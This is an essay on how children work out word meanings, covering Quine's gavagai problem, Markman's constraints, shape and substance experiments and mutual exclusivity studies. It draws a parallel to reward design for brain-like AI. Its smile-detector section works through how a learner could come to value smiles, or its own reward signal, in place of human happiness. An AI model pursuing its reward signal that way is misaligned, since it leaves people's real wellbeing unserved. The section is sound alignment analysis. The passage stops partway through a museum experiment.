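# How children work out what words refer to, and what this implies for the design of reward in brain-like AI

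## The problem of reference, in words and in rewards

Children learn most of their first words by hearing other people use them. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture slides *Word learning* put the first words at about twelve months of age and a six-year-old's vocabulary at about 10,000 words. People rarely define these words for the child. An adult looks at something, handles it or points to it while talking, and the child has to work out the word's referent, which is the thing, kind or property the word picks out. Almost any scene contains many candidates, and developmental psychologists have long asked how children choose among them.

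Designers of artificial intelligence face a similar question. They can train a system by rewarding it according to a fixed rule written in advance. If the system learns all its concepts from experience, the concept the designers want it to care about does not yet exist when they write the rule, so the rule cannot mention it. The designers control only when the reward arrives, and many concepts may fit those moments, much as many meanings fit the moments when a child hears a word.

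### Quine's rabbit

In *Word and Object*, the philosopher Quine (1960) gave the best-known statement of the problem about words. He imagined a linguist among people whose language is unrelated to any other and who have no interpreter. The linguist can observe only what the speakers do and what is going on around them. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "Rabbit" as a first guess.

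The linguist can easily rule out some rival guesses, such as that "Gavagai" means "animal" or "white", by asking questions. Listening alone may never rule them out, because someone who says "rabbit" on seeing a white rabbit might also agree to call it "white". So the linguist has to ask "Gavagai?" in front of a brown rabbit, then a white bird, and see whether speakers agree. Even the words for "yes" and "no" take guesswork, and Quine's linguist looks for them by repeating speakers' own remarks back to them and noting the replies. After enough questions, the linguist knows roughly which stimulations would prompt a speaker to agree or disagree. Quine calls these the "stimulus meaning" of the sentence, and by this measure "Gavagai" and "Rabbit" match.

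The match still leaves the referent open. Quine lists five things that the word could pick out:

- a whole rabbit that lasts through time;
- a stage of a rabbit, meaning a brief slice of its life;
- an undetached part of a rabbit, such as an ear still on the animal;
- the fusion of all rabbits, a single scattered object made up of every rabbit there is;
- rabbithood, the property that all rabbits share.

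Wherever there is a rabbit, there is also a rabbit stage, an undetached rabbit part, a piece of the fusion of all rabbits and an instance of rabbithood. Observing what prompts a speaker to agree that a word applies therefore cannot show which of these the word refers to. Pointing does not help, because anyone who points at one points at all five.

Questions about identity don't settle what "gavagai" refers to, because the linguist must first translate the local expression for "is the same as". In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, the linguist points to the rabbit's ear, then to its foot, and asks whether this gavagai is the same as that one. A "yes" seems to rule out rabbit parts, because an ear and a foot are different parts. But if the local expression means "is part of the same rabbit as", "gavagai"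 could still refer to rabbit parts. A change in the translation of one expression can always make up for a change in another.

### No fact, or too little evidence

Quine concluded from this that translation is indeterminate. He held that several translations fit everything there is to fit, and that there is no fact about which of them is right. He accepted that people translate successfully. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine* explains, he judged success by how smoothly conversation runs, and thought that it could run smoothly on more than one translation.

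Noam Chomsky objected that the argument shows only ordinary underdetermination, in which the evidence so far fits several hypotheses equally well. Every scientific theory goes beyond its evidence, and nobody concludes from this that there are no facts about tables and trees. Underdetermination limits what an observer can know without changing the facts. Quine replied that even all the physical facts about the world would not settle which translation is correct.

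That reply rests on a particular view of reference, which George (2014) explains in *Quine's Indeterminacy*. For Quine, saying that "gavagai" refers to rabbits means only that a translation pairing it with "rabbit" fits the speakers' behaviour. If reference were a hidden natural relation between words and things, the same argument would establish only underdetermination. Other critics attacked the rabbit example directly. Williams (2008), in *Gavagai again*, cites proposed counterexamples by Gareth Evans and Jerry Fodor, as well as later attempts to patch the argument.

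Psychologists can study how children learn words without settling this dispute. They work on the weaker problem and assume that it has a right answer, so that a parent who says "rabbit" means rabbits and a child who applies the word to ears is wrong. Markman (1991), in *The whole-object, taxonomic, and mutual exclusivity assumptions as initial constraints*, treats word learning as a problem of induction, which means getting from a few examples to a general rule. She argues that even an intelligent adult would never finish by considering every possible hypothesis and waiting for evidence to eliminate all but one. Children must therefore start with biases that lead them to consider some likely hypotheses first.

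The rival meanings changed along with the problem. Samuelson and McMurray's *What does it take to learn a word?* lists "rabbit", "hopping", "fluffy", "dinner" and "get it!" as candidates for "gavagai". Quine's linguist could have ruled out most of the wrong ones by questioning speakers. If they also say "gavagai" when the rabbit is asleep, for example, the word doesn't mean "hopping". The MIT slides add a candidate in the spirit of the philosopher Nelson Goodman, in which the word means a rabbit up to a certain year and carrots after that. No observation before that year counts against it. More evidence could therefore solve a large part of the psychologists' problem, given time, but evidence alone will never solve the rest.

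A child learning a word has to work out both which object the speaker means and which category the word covers, and these two problems are easy to confuse. *Word learning as category formation* (2025) gives the example of an adult who points at a pet and says "dog". The child may see at once that the adult means the animal and not the dishwasher, but still not know whether the word is the pet's own name or covers all pets, all dogs, only poodles, all mammals, or anything spotted.

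Both choices require the child to already have candidate concepts. *Easy Words* (Gleitman and Trueswell, 2018) describes early word learning as a mapping between two sets of categories, word forms and concepts. A dog looks different from every angle and in every light, so the child needs a concept that all these views evoke before "dog" can attach to it. A learner without that concept cannot choose it as the word's meaning, however good the evidence.

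### A reward for smiles

To see the problem of reference in rewards, suppose some designers want a machine that cares whether the people around it are happy. They cannot write "happiness" into the machine, so they build a simple detector for smiling faces and connect it to the reward.

A reward function is the rule that decides when and how strongly a learner is rewarded. The reward is a number that the training procedure uses to adjust the learner, so that whatever led to a high number becomes more likely in future. It need not involve pleasure. Here, the rule gives 1 when the detector registers a smiling face and 0 otherwise. The designers write the rule once, and the learner's experience does not change it.

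A value function is the learner's estimate, based on experience, of how much reward a situation or plan will bring. The learner needs one because the reward comes too late to guide a choice. Suppose that footsteps in the hall lead to a smile on eight days out of ten. The learner will eventually give footsteps a value of about 0.8, although footsteps themselves have never brought any reward. It chooses between plans by comparing these estimates, so the reward function affects what it pursues only through what it has learned from past rewards. A valued concept is a learned concept to which the value function has assigned a high value, so that the learner plans for it.

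Which concept will that be? At least four fit the designers' intentions or the detector's behaviour well enough to be serious candidates: smiles, people being happy, people being present, and the reward signal itself. If every visitor in training is cheerful and smiling, all four occur together. Let the value of a situation be a simple weighted sum,

V = a × (smiling face in view) + b × (happy person) + c × (person present) + d × (reward signal on),

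where each bracket counts as 1 if the description applies and 0 if it does not. A cheerful visit brings a reward of 1, so the weights must satisfy a + b + c + d = 1. That is all the visits can establish. Putting the whole weight on happiness fits them exactly, and so does putting it all on smiles or sharing it equally among the four.

The candidates come apart only in less usual situations:

| Situation | Smiling face in view | Happy person | Person present | Reward signal on |
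|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cheerful visitor smiles | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| A photograph of a smiling face lies on an empty desk | yes | no | no | yes |
| A contented visitor reads with a straight face | no | yes | yes | no |
| A bored visitor waits | no | no | yes | no |
| A fault switches the signal on in an empty room | no | no | no | yes |

Suppose the learner meets all five and adjusts its weights until they predict every reward correctly. The photograph gives a + d = 1, which leaves b + c = 0. The bored visitor gives c = 0, and hence b = 0, so happiness has no weight. Smiles and the reward signal still share the weight until the fault occurs. The fault gives d = 1 and a = 0, so the only concept left is the reward signal, which by construction matches the reward in every row. Real learners need not fit their experience so exactly, and a young one may have no concept of its own reward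 signal, but the pressure to predict rewards correctly favours that concept.

The analogy with words also weakens here. A child who takes "rabbit" to mean "ear" will keep hearing people use the word for rabbits, so further experience can correct the mistake. The detector responds to smiles, so whenever smiles and happiness don't coincide, further experience moves the learner towards smiles and away from happiness, the concept its designers had in mind.

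### The Learning Subsystem and the Steering Subsystem

The example matters because, on one account, the human brain is built this way. In *Two subsystems*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2026) divides the brain into a part that learns its content within a lifetime and a part that does not. He developed the division with brain-like AGI in mind, meaning a hypothetical general AI that learns and chooses by algorithms similar to the brain's.

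The Learning Subsystem makes up more than 90 per cent of the brain by volume and includes the cortex, the striatum, the hippocampus and the cerebellum. Byrnes holds that the genome supplies its learning algorithms and general layout, but that its connections start out more or less random and its early outputs are useless to the animal. The subsystem then learns a model of the world from experience. It contains all of a person's concepts, such as soy sauce and debt, as well as the value function.

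The Steering Subsystem is the rest of the brain, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. It holds reactions that the genome specifies, such as getting goosebumps in the cold, and it sends rewards and other teaching signals to the Learning Subsystem. It also has its own sensory processing. Byrnes gives the example of a mouse, which runs from an expanding dark blob overhead because such a blob is often a bird. The genome could not wire that reaction to neurons in the visual cortex, because no one can predict which neurons there will come to represent the blob, if any do. The genome has to wire it to a cruder detector outside the cortex instead.

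The smile detector corresponds to a circuit of this second kind, and "people being happy" to a concept of the first. Byrnes proposes that learned circuits connect the two by predicting the innate reactions from whatever the learner is currently thinking. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone, who defends the model in the magazine Asterisk, concedes that its details are far from validated and that it may have little relevance to AI safety if large language models turn out to need no such architecture.

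### Where help could come from

Byrnes notes that the same learning algorithm can master chess or Go, depending on its reward and data. Marblestone similarly separates a system's architecture and learning rule from its training signals, and thinks that AI research has neglected the signals. For the problem of reference, it is useful to treat attention separately too. A learner could then find help in four places: the learning algorithm's built-in biases, what attention selects, what the reward or teaching signal responds to, and the data.

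Every learning algorithm favours some hypotheses over others. A child who already sees the world as made up of solid, cohesive things will try "rabbit" long before "rabbit stage", and the MIT slides suggest that this may be why children prefer whole objects when learning words. Markman's three assumptions are also proposals about the learner: a new word names a whole object, extends to things of the same kind, and belongs to something that does not yet have a name. With the smile detector, an algorithm that prefers whatever is easiest to compute would probably favour smiles over happiness, because happiness has to be inferred.

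Attention acts earlier, by limiting what the learner takes in. A child looking only at the rabbit does not need to rule out the grass. Samuelson and McMurray point out that a simple tendency to look at whatever is in the mother's hands could lead to the same choices as a real inference about what she means. It is uncertain how much of a scene infants take in when they hear a label, according to *Selective Attention in Early Word Learning* (2025), although many theories assume that they face the full range of candidates. A machine that attended only to mouths when its reward arrived would have little from which to form a concept of happiness, compared with one that also took in what people said and what had just happened to them.

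Designers can also change what the signal responds to. Parents do something similar when they answer a child's attempt at a word with "Yes, dog" or a correction, since their answer depends on whether the child used the word properly. The smile detector could require a warm voice along with the smile. Photographs would then produce no reward, and the signal would track happiness more closely, though a good actor would still trigger it.

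The data may resolve much of the ambiguity without any of this. *What have we learned from 15 years of research* (2023) reports the argument that reference is ambiguous only when each occasion is considered by itself. Over many occasions, "gavagai" should coincide with rabbits more often than with grass, so a learner who keeps count can work out the meaning. Psychologists call this cross-situational learning. The designers of the smile-rewarded machine can also influence what it learns by choosing what it encounters and in what order. For example, they might keep photographs away from it until it has a concept of happiness.

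Theories of word learning differ mainly in emphasis. *Does the public know what researchers know?* (2023) sorts them into constraint theories, which emphasize biases in the child, sociopragmatic theories, which emphasize social understanding, and domain-general theories, which emphasize ordinary learning and attention. All three can be partly right, but the difference still matters to an engineer, who would have to copy a bias in the algorithm quite differently from a regularity in the data.

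### How to tell whether a constraint is innate

It matters just as much whether a constraint is innate, meaning that it comes from the genome's instructions and not from the experience in question. The designers of a brain-like AGI would have to write an innate constraint into the system themselves, whereas a learned one might appear without their help if the system had a suitable algorithm and experience. *Unlearning Incorrect Associations in Word Learning* (2025) describes how Quine's problem led to the view that children need innate constraints, and how accounts based on statistical learning later challenged it.

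Early onset is the most obvious evidence that a bias is innate. If newborns already turn towards faces, they have had very little time to learn to do so, and Byrnes cites such observations in favour of an innate mechanism in the brainstem. The inference weakens quickly with age. By eighteen months a child has seen many objects and heard many names, so a bias that appears then could have been learned from the first few dozen words. Even newborns have some experience, since they can hear voices before birth.

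An ability that appears early may also be learned from something simpler. Marblestone describes a computational model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman (2012) in which the only innate ingredients are a detector for one thing setting another in motion and a detector for faces. The system uses the motion detector to learn to recognise hands. It then learns to read the direction of gaze by assuming that eyes tend to look towards hands. An infant built like this would follow other people's gaze at an early age, even though its genome contained no instruction about gaze. Late onset doesn't prove that something is learned either, since puberty comes late and isn't learned.

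A more direct test is whether the bias develops in learners who lack the experience that supposedly teaches it. Researchers study blind children, whose access to other people's gaze is very different, and children who grow up with a signed language. Each comparison tests only the experience that differs, so a bias that develops in blind children may still depend on touch or speech.

The third kind of evidence is whether a bias appears across populations. The MIT slides cite Kaluli families in Papua New Guinea, who do not label objects for their children as many American parents do. If Kaluli and American children share a bias, it is unlikely to come from labelling games. It could still come from experience common to all children, who grow up among solid objects that hold together when they move. Differences between populations are also informative, but they do not rule out an innate starting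 point that later experience strengthens or overrides.

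## Choice experiments on whole objects and kinds

Researchers had to show that children follow a constraint on word meaning before asking whether it is innate. Most of the evidence comes from one simple task. An adult shows a child something, gives it a made-up name such as "dax", and asks the child to pick out another dax from two or three things. Each of these matches the first in a different way, so the choice indicates what the child took the word to mean. A weakness of the method is that a child who thinks none of them is a dax usually has to pick one anyway.

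### Cows, pigs and milk

Young children often group things that occur together in events. When asked to sort objects, they may put scissors with paper, because scissors cut paper, or a dog with its bone. If they treated words the same way, they might think that "dog" covers both dogs and bones.

Markman and Hutchinson (1984) tested whether hearing a word changes how children group things. *The Absence of a Shape Bias in Children's Word Learning* (Cimpian and Markman, 2005) describes the design. Preschool children saw an object such as a cow. Half of them heard a name for it in "puppet language", such as "dax", and had to find "another dax". The other half heard no name and had to find "another one". Both groups chose between a pig, which is the same kind of thing as a cow, and milk, which goes with cows. The children who had heard the word chose the pig more often.

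Without the group that heard no word, we couldn't tell whether the word affected the children's choices. Children who heard "dax" might have chosen the pig because they liked it better, or because they put animals together whatever anyone says. Such preferences would affect both groups equally, because both had the same choices, so the difference between them must come from the word. Markman and Hutchinson concluded that children have a taxonomic bias, a tendency to extend a new word to things of the same kind and not to things that merely go together.

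Their experiment did not show whether the word led children to look for the same kind of thing or only for something of a similar shape, because a pig looks much more like a cow than milk does.

### Shape or kind

Landau, Smith and Jones (1988) taught young children a new noun for an unfamiliar object and found that the children extended it to other objects by shape, paying much less attention to size or texture. This tendency, called the shape bias, depends on the type of word as well as on the object. In later experiments by the same group, three-year-olds extended a new noun by shape but a new adjective by colour or texture (summarised in *Perception, ontology, and word meaning*, Soja, Carey and Spelke, 1992).

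Shape and kind are easier to separate with familiar objects, because a child knows little about an unfamiliar object except its appearance. Baldwin (1992) gave preschoolers a new word for something they knew, such as a flower, and asked them to choose between a wheel, which has a similar shape, and a tree, which is also a plant. They chose the similar shape on 54 per cent of trials. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so the result shows little more than that they had no clear preference for kind.

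Imai, Gentner and Uchida (1994) found a stronger effect when three- and five-year-olds chose among three pictures. When the new word named a carrot, for example, the choices were a nail (same shape), a rabbit (goes with carrots) and a potato (same kind). The children chose the same shape on 62 per cent of trials, compared with 33 per cent expected from guessing.

Cimpian and Markman argue that the task itself produced these results. Preschoolers often don't realise that a carrot and a potato are both vegetables, so they may have thought that none of the pictures showed another dax. In a similar experiment by Chouinard (1999), 43 per cent of participants did not want to choose any of the options, and many children searched the room for something better. The pictures also made shape stand out because they were simple drawings of isolated objects, many of them round or rod-shaped. Some children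 may have thought they were learning a word for "round".

Cimpian and Markman tested this explanation in six experiments with preschoolers. The shape bias disappeared when the objects had more complex shapes, when the pictures showed them in a natural setting, or when the children did not have to choose. Children preferred a choice from the same everyday category as the original, even though its shape was different.

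These experiments used familiar objects, so they do not overturn Landau, Smith and Jones's finding about unfamiliar ones. Cimpian and Markman accept that shape is a useful clue to kind. Both sets of results make sense if children look for things of the same kind and rely on shape when they have no better clue.

Children who assume that a new word refers to things of the same kind (the taxonomic bias) still have to work out how broad that kind is. Psychologists call "rabbit" a basic-level category, between "animal" and "brush rabbit", because rabbits look similar to one another and different from most other animals. *Children's hypotheses about word meanings* reports that three- and four-year-olds generally do not assume that new words apply at the basic level, although doing so would help them. They favoured that level only when they could translate the new word into a basic-level word they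 already knew. The taxonomic bias therefore rules out "dogs and bones" as a meaning of "dog", but not "poodle" or "animal".

### Solid objects and soft stuff

A new word might name an object, a part of it, its colour or its material. Children tend to assume that it names the whole object, which is called the whole-object bias. The slides from MIT OpenCourseWare illustrate this with the word "pewter". When an adult says "This is pewter" about an unfamiliar object, children take the word to name the object, but if they already have a name for the object, they take "pewter" to name a property such as the material.

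*Ontological categories guide young children's inductions of word meaning* (Soja, Carey and Spelke, 1991) compared names for objects with names for substances. In the first experiment, 24 children aged 22 to 27 months heard new words for four solid objects and four non-solid substances. For example, the experimenter showed a child a T-shaped metal pipe fitting and said "This is my blicket". The child then had to point to the blicket, choosing between a plastic fitting of the same shape and several small pieces of metal. On a substance trial, the experimenter might name a single pile of hair gel, and the child would then choose between several small piles of the same gel and a single pile of hand cream mixed with gravel.

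Most children chose the plastic fitting and the gel, ignoring the material of solid objects and the arrangement of substances. A child who always matched the shape and number of the original would also have chosen the plastic fitting, but would have chosen the single pile of hand cream over the gel.

The objects in this experiment had striking shapes, though, while the substances lay in plain piles, so children might have matched whatever stood out most. The second experiment used objects with simple shapes, such as pyramids and pancakes, and arranged most of the substances in complicated shapes. Adults who compared drawings of the two sets agreed that the substances had the more complex shapes. The children's choices hardly changed. The table gives the percentage of choices that fit the proposed rule. Its figures for the first experiment come from Soja (1987), *Ontological Constraints on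 2-Year-Olds' Induction of Word Meanings*, the thesis that first reported it. Guessing would give 50 per cent throughout.

| Children | Solid objects: chose the same shape in a new material | Substances: chose the same substance in a new arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Age 2, first experiment, heard "my blicket", "my stad" | 93% | 76% |
| Age 2, first experiment, heard "a blicket", "stad" | 94% | 63% |
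| Age 2, second experiment | 89% | 68% |
| Age 2½, second experiment | 91% | 84% |

When a third experiment left out the names, children's choices followed a different pattern. Hearing a word changed what children chose, as in Markman and Hutchinson's study.

Soja and colleagues designed these experiments to test another of Quine's ideas, that children learn to distinguish objects from stuff by learning grammar. English speakers say "a cup" and "another cup" but "some sand", and linguists call "cup" a count noun and "sand" a mass noun. In Quine's view, children don't think of a cup as a single thing that can be counted until they master this difference. Before then, "Mama" and "water" would both refer to something that turns up here and there in their experience.

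The results are evidence against this. Many of the two-year-olds did not yet distinguish count nouns from mass nouns in their own speech, and those who did were no better at the task. The wording "a blicket" or "stad" did not help either, as the table shows. So two-year-olds seem to treat objects and substances differently before they have learned the grammar that marks the difference.

It is less clear that the children thought of the solid objects as individual things. In *Does learning a language require the child to reconceptualize the world*, Carey (1994) points out that a baby could recognise bottles by shape without being able to think of "two bottles" or "the same bottle I had yesterday". In the object trials, the small pieces differed from the original in both shape and number, so a child could have chosen correctly by shape alone. Soja accepted that a rule such as "for solid objects,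 go by shape" would fit the first experiment equally well.

### Adults who heard mostly colour words

Children might expect words to name objects because most of the words they hear do. In *A distributional perspective on the gavagai problem in early word learning*, Aslin and Wang (2021) tested how much the mix of words matters by teaching adults an artificial vocabulary for six shapes and three colours. On each trial, an adult saw one coloured shape and heard a word for the shape, a word for the colour, or both. Nobody told the participants which was which. Six groups heard different mixtures of words.

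One group of 28 participants heard a colour word on all 432 trials and a shape word on only a quarter of them. On average, each colour word occurred on 144 trials and each shape word on 18. In the test, participants chose which of two pictures a word described, and were right 78 per cent of the time for colour words and 69 per cent for shape words. That difference is small given that they had heard each colour word eight times as often. Another group, which heard colour and shape words on equal numbers of trials, scored 65 per cent for colour and 87 per cent for shape.

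A second experiment tested whether another 28 adults could apply the words to new things. They heard colour words on half the trials and shape words on the other half, then chose between a familiar shape in a new colour and a new shape in a familiar colour. For shape words, 94 per cent of their choices were correct. For colour words, only 32 per cent were, well below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, because they usually chose the familiar shape. Each person had only a few such trials, and Aslin and Wang are cautious about why they did so.

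The experiments show that a preference for object names can persist despite much contrary evidence. They cannot show where the preference comes from, because adults have spent a lifetime learning names for objects, and Aslin and Wang acknowledge that early experience may have produced it. Shape is also only a rough substitute for the whole object.

Their own explanation is that infants have limited memories. Parents name things quickly, and an infant who hears a name may retain only the object's overall form. Without finer details such as colour, the infant has fewer possible meanings to consider. They doubt that the bias comes from hearing more object words, because parents use these only slightly more often than property words.

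Soja had rejected a related explanation, that young children don't notice most properties. Infants can categorise things by colour, orientation, number and every other feature that researchers had tested. But this does not rule out a limit on memory. An infant might learn to recognise a colour after many repetitions and still fail to remember it when a parent names something once. Aslin and Wang cite evidence that nine-month-olds find it hard to keep even two properties in mind. A memory limit works less well as an explanation for the adults in their experiments, who had hundreds of trials to learn three colours.

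### Words that break the rules

The most direct objection to Markman's assumptions is that children learn many words that violate them. Bloom (1994), in *Possible names*, lists examples from young children's speech:

- "milk" and "water" name substances;
- "Fred" and "she" pick out individuals and do not extend to others of the same kind;
- "forest" and "family" name collections;
- "bath", "breakfast" and "week" do not name objects at all;
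- "up", "more" and "bye" are not even nouns.

These exceptions are common. Bloom cites a study by Nelson and colleagues (1993) of 45 children aged 20 months, in which only about half of their nouns named ordinary kinds of objects.

Markman answers that the biases are defaults. A child starts with the whole object and gives up that guess when something else overrides it. Bloom accepts that this is possible, but warns that it could make the theory impossible to refute. If a child learns "Fred" correctly, a defender can always say that people are special and override the taxonomic bias. The theory needs to specify in advance what overrides a default. The "pewter" example specifies one such case, in which a child is predicted to look for another meaning if the object already has a name.

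Bloom objects mainly to the explanation of the experiments. He agrees that two- and three-year-olds behave as the proposed constraints predict, and that a child usually guesses first that a new word for an unfamiliar object names that kind of object. But he wants a theory that also explains how children learn "Fred" and "forest", because those words pose the same problem of induction.

He proposes that children connect grammatical categories with broad types of meaning. A count noun names a kind of individual. An individual can be a rabbit, a forest or a nap, so "forest" and "nap" are no longer exceptions. Katz, Baker and Macnamara (1974) found that even 17-month-old girls use grammar in a similar way. When they heard a doll called "Dax", they applied the word only to that doll, but when they heard "a dax", they extended it to other dolls of the same type.

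Grammar has less influence when the new word applies to a solid object. Soja and colleagues found that the wording made no difference, and they mention a further test that deliberately used mass nouns for objects and count nouns for substances. The children's choices for objects did not change, and their choices for substances changed only among those who already used both types of noun in their own speech. At this age, solidity seems to guide the first guess, and grammar begins to matter as children learn it. Bloom himself says that grammar alone cannot explain word learning.

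The comparisons with and without a name show that words affect children's choices, and one of Soja's experiments also suggests that the biases may apply only to words. She gave children a heavy object and asked which of two others would also be heavy. The children chose by material rather than by kind of object, although they did the opposite when choosing what a name applied to. They can therefore pay attention to material when it is useful.

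A child could give both sets of answers using general knowledge and reasoning, without a special rule for words. It would be enough to understand that material is a good guide to weight and kind is a good guide to what people call things. The experiments show that children treat a request for "another dax" differently from other questions, but not whether a mechanism dedicated to language is responsible.

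Bloom also argues that some constraints must exist before word learning begins. If children need the whole-object bias to learn words, they cannot get it by noticing that the words they know refer to whole objects. This is a good argument about the first words, but a child could learn later words using a bias picked up from the first few. Training studies suggest that the shape bias can develop in this way. The children in Soja and colleagues' experiments were at least 22 months old, so they may already have learned their biases from earlier words.

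### Objects before words

Infants cannot take part in these choice experiments, but researchers can measure where they look and for how long. Infants tend to look longer at events they do not expect. For example, if they look longer when an object seems to vanish, they presumably expected it to stay where it was.

Elizabeth Spelke used this method and related ones to study what infants treat as a single object. By four months, they group surfaces into one object if the surfaces move together, keep a stable boundary and follow a continuous path. Rabbits and cups meet these conditions, but sand and water don't, because they spread and break apart. A rabbit's ear doesn't move independently of the rabbit, so an infant who groups surfaces this way has a reason to pick out the rabbit before its parts.

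*Do constraints on word meanings reflect prelinguistic cognitive architecture* (Carey, 1997) describes an experiment by Spelke and colleagues (1995) with infants aged four and a half months. The infants watched a stage with two screens. An object came out from the left side of the left screen and went back behind it. After a pause, an identical object came out from the right side of the right screen and went back. Nothing appeared in the gap between the screens. An adult would conclude that there were two objects, because one could not cross the gap unseen. When the experimenters removed the screens, the infants looked longer if there was only one object. They responded differently if an object had crossed the gap in plain view, so the two screens alone did not make them expect two objects.

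Wynn (1992) found something similar in infants of the same age. She hid a doll behind a screen and added a second doll while the infants watched. When the screen came down, they looked longer at one doll or three than at two. Several other groups have repeated this result. The infants were keeping track of objects they could no longer see, so the ability involves more than vision. It also meets part of Carey's strict standard, since the infants distinguished one object from two that looked alike.

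Carey and Huntley-Fenner extended the method to piles of sand. Before the test, some infants handled a solid object shaped like a pile of sand, while others watched real sand pouring back and forth. Carey concluded from this research that infants distinguish countable objects from stuff before they learn to speak. She also argued that the concept of an object is probably innate, because other studies show that infants two and a half to three months old expect hidden objects to go on existing.

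The evidence that infants represent whole objects long before they understand words is strong, because it comes from different tasks and several groups have found the same results. The case that this ability is innate is weaker, because a ten-week-old infant has already seen many things move. Carey's conclusion would also be hard to reconcile with Byrnes's model, in which the Learning Subsystem has to learn all its concepts. On that model, infants would have to learn about objects very quickly, perhaps with help from innate circuits in the Steering Subsystem that respond to movement.

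The link between object perception and word learning is even less direct. Soja and colleagues point out that infants could distinguish objects from stuff without using the distinction to learn words. The best evidence that children do use it is that two-year-olds' guesses about words depend on the same distinction. They ignore material when something is solid and holds together, and ignore shape when it does not. None of these experiments shows that the early ability causes the later bias, but if it does, children don't need a special rule that words name whole objects.

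## Choice experiments on mutual exclusivity

In the "pewter" example, children who could already name an object looked for something else that the new word could mean. Psychologists call this tendency mutual exclusivity. They have mostly studied it in a simpler situation, where the new word could refer to a second object.

### A ball and a whisk

In the standard task, an adult shows a child a ball and a whisk and says "Show me the dax". The child knows the word "ball" but has no word for whisks. Most children choose the whisk. In the best-known early version, Markman and Wachtel (1988) showed three-year-olds pairs such as a cup and some tongs. *Children's Avoidance of Lexical Overlap* (Diesendruck and Markson, 2001) reports that the children chose the object they had no name for about 80 per cent of the time.

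Some of Markman and Wachtel's six studies used only one object, so children had to find the meaning within it. *Interactions between mutual exclusivity and lexical contrast in word learning* (Skolnick, 2003) describes the last study, which resembled the "pewter" example. Children took "chrome" to be a material when they saw a cup, but the name of the object when they saw a pair of tongs. They treated words for parts the same way. The lecture slides *Word learning biases* give the examples "boom", for a part of a fire truck, and "platform", for a part of a microscope. Children applied the new word to a noticeable part of the object if they already knew the object's name, and to the whole object if they didn't.

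Exclusion can also lead children to the wrong meaning. Au and Markman (1987) showed three- and four-year-olds a square made of rattan and said that it was not red and not green but mauve. The children were more likely to think that "mauve" meant the material than the colour. Skolnick suggests that a child who thinks the square is purple already has a word for its colour, and "square" covers its shape, so only the material still lacks a name. Au and Laframboise (1990) had more success when they first asked children to name the colour and then corrected them by saying "It's not purple, it's mauve". Excluding meanings in this way depends on the child having learned the earlier words correctly.

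Markman and Wachtel introduced the term "mutual exclusivity" for their explanation that children assume each object has only one name. Researchers who reject that explanation often still use the term for the effect itself.

### Infants from 14 to 17 months

Halberda (2003), in *The development of a word-learning strategy*, tested younger children by measuring where they looked. Each infant sat on a parent's lap in front of two screens. One showed a car and the other a phototube, an electronic component that infants have no name for. Nothing happened for three seconds, so Halberda could measure which object the infant already preferred. A recorded voice then said something like "Look at that dax", and he measured whether the infant looked at the phototube more than before.

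The results depended on age:

- 16 infants aged about 17 months looked more at the phototube;
- 10 infants aged about 16 months showed no clear change;
- 11 infants aged about 14 months looked more at the car.

The youngest infants knew the familiar words. When they heard "car", "cup" or "ball", they looked at the right object as reliably as the older ones did. Hearing "dax", rather than boredom with the phototube, made them turn towards the car. Another 11 infants of the same age heard only "Look at that", and they did not turn towards it.

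Halberda suggests that the 14-month-olds may have started a process of elimination and not finished it, checking whether the car could be the dax and then running out of time or failing to move on. Alternatively, hearing any name may make infants look at an object whose name they know. He proposes testing this by showing the car and the phototube and saying "Look at the ball". If any name has this effect, 14-month-olds should look at the car again.

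The exact ages are uncertain because the groups were so small and there was only one new word and one new object. Grassmann (2009) cites a study by Markman and colleagues (2003) in which children avoided second names by 16 months. But children have already begun to talk by then, so Halberda concludes that they learn their first words without this strategy. To use it, they would already need to know some words, since a child who doesn't know "ball" has no reason to rule out the ball as the meaning of a new word.

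The same requirement limits how much mutual exclusivity could help with the problem of reference in rewards. A child can rule out the ball because people use a different word for it. The smile-rewarded machine receives only one kind of signal, so it can't rule anything out this way.

### The size of the effect

*The role of developmental change and linguistic experience in the mutual exclusivity effect* (Lewis, Cristiano and colleagues, 2020) is a meta-analysis of 48 papers. The papers used two versions of the task. In one, the child chose between a familiar object and a new one. In the other, both objects were new, but the experimenter had just taught the child a name for one.

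The papers gave 146 estimates of the effect, which Lewis and colleagues expressed as Cohen's d:

d = (average score − score expected from guessing) / standard deviation of the scores

The standard deviation measures how much scores vary from child to child. Suppose children choose the new object on 84 per cent of trials on average, guessing would give 50 per cent, and the standard deviation is 21 percentage points. Then d is (84 − 50)/21, or about 1.6.

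| Children and task | Estimates | Average d | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 146 | 1.27 | 0.99 to 1.55 |
| Typically developing, one familiar object and one new | 101 | 1.37 | 1.00 to 1.75 |
| Typically developing, two new objects | 18 | 1.29 | 0.69 to 1.89 |
| Multilingual | 12 | 0.57 | −0.13 to 1.28 |
| Non-typically developing | 15 | 1.46 | 0.64 to 2.27 |

Psychologists usually call a d of 0.8 large, so 1.27 is very large. If scores followed a bell curve, about nine children in ten would have chosen the new object more often than guessing would predict. Published averages can be too high if researchers tend not to publish failed experiments, but many unpublished failures would be needed to cancel an effect of this size.

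The average also hides a steep rise with age. For typically developing children choosing between a familiar and a new object, the line that Lewis and colleagues fitted to the data is

d = −5.69 + 2.08 × ln(age in months),

where ln is the natural logarithm. It gives a d of about 0.3 at 18 months, 0.9 at two years and 1.8 at three years. It crosses zero at about 15 months, close to the age at which Halberda's infants stopped favouring the familiar object.

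The multilingual estimate is much less certain. Its interval includes both zero and an effect nearly as large as that of other children. When Lewis and colleagues allowed for age, the effect was 0.61 larger in monolingual children, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06). A weaker effect in multilingual children would make sense, because a child who hears two languages often hears two names for the same thing.

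The non-typically developing group included children with autism, Down syndrome, language impairments or hearing loss. Their average effect size looks higher than that of typically developing children only because many of them were older. Their d was 0.80 lower than that of typically developing children of the same age. They still showed the effect, and it also grew with age.

### Vocabulary and familiarity

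Older children have larger vocabularies, so the effect could grow with age because the brain matures or because children learn more language. Lewis and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations in an experiment with 154 two- and three-year-olds at a museum. On a tablet, a cartoon fox asked each child to touch objects such as a ball or a funnel. The children then took a 20-word vocabulary test.

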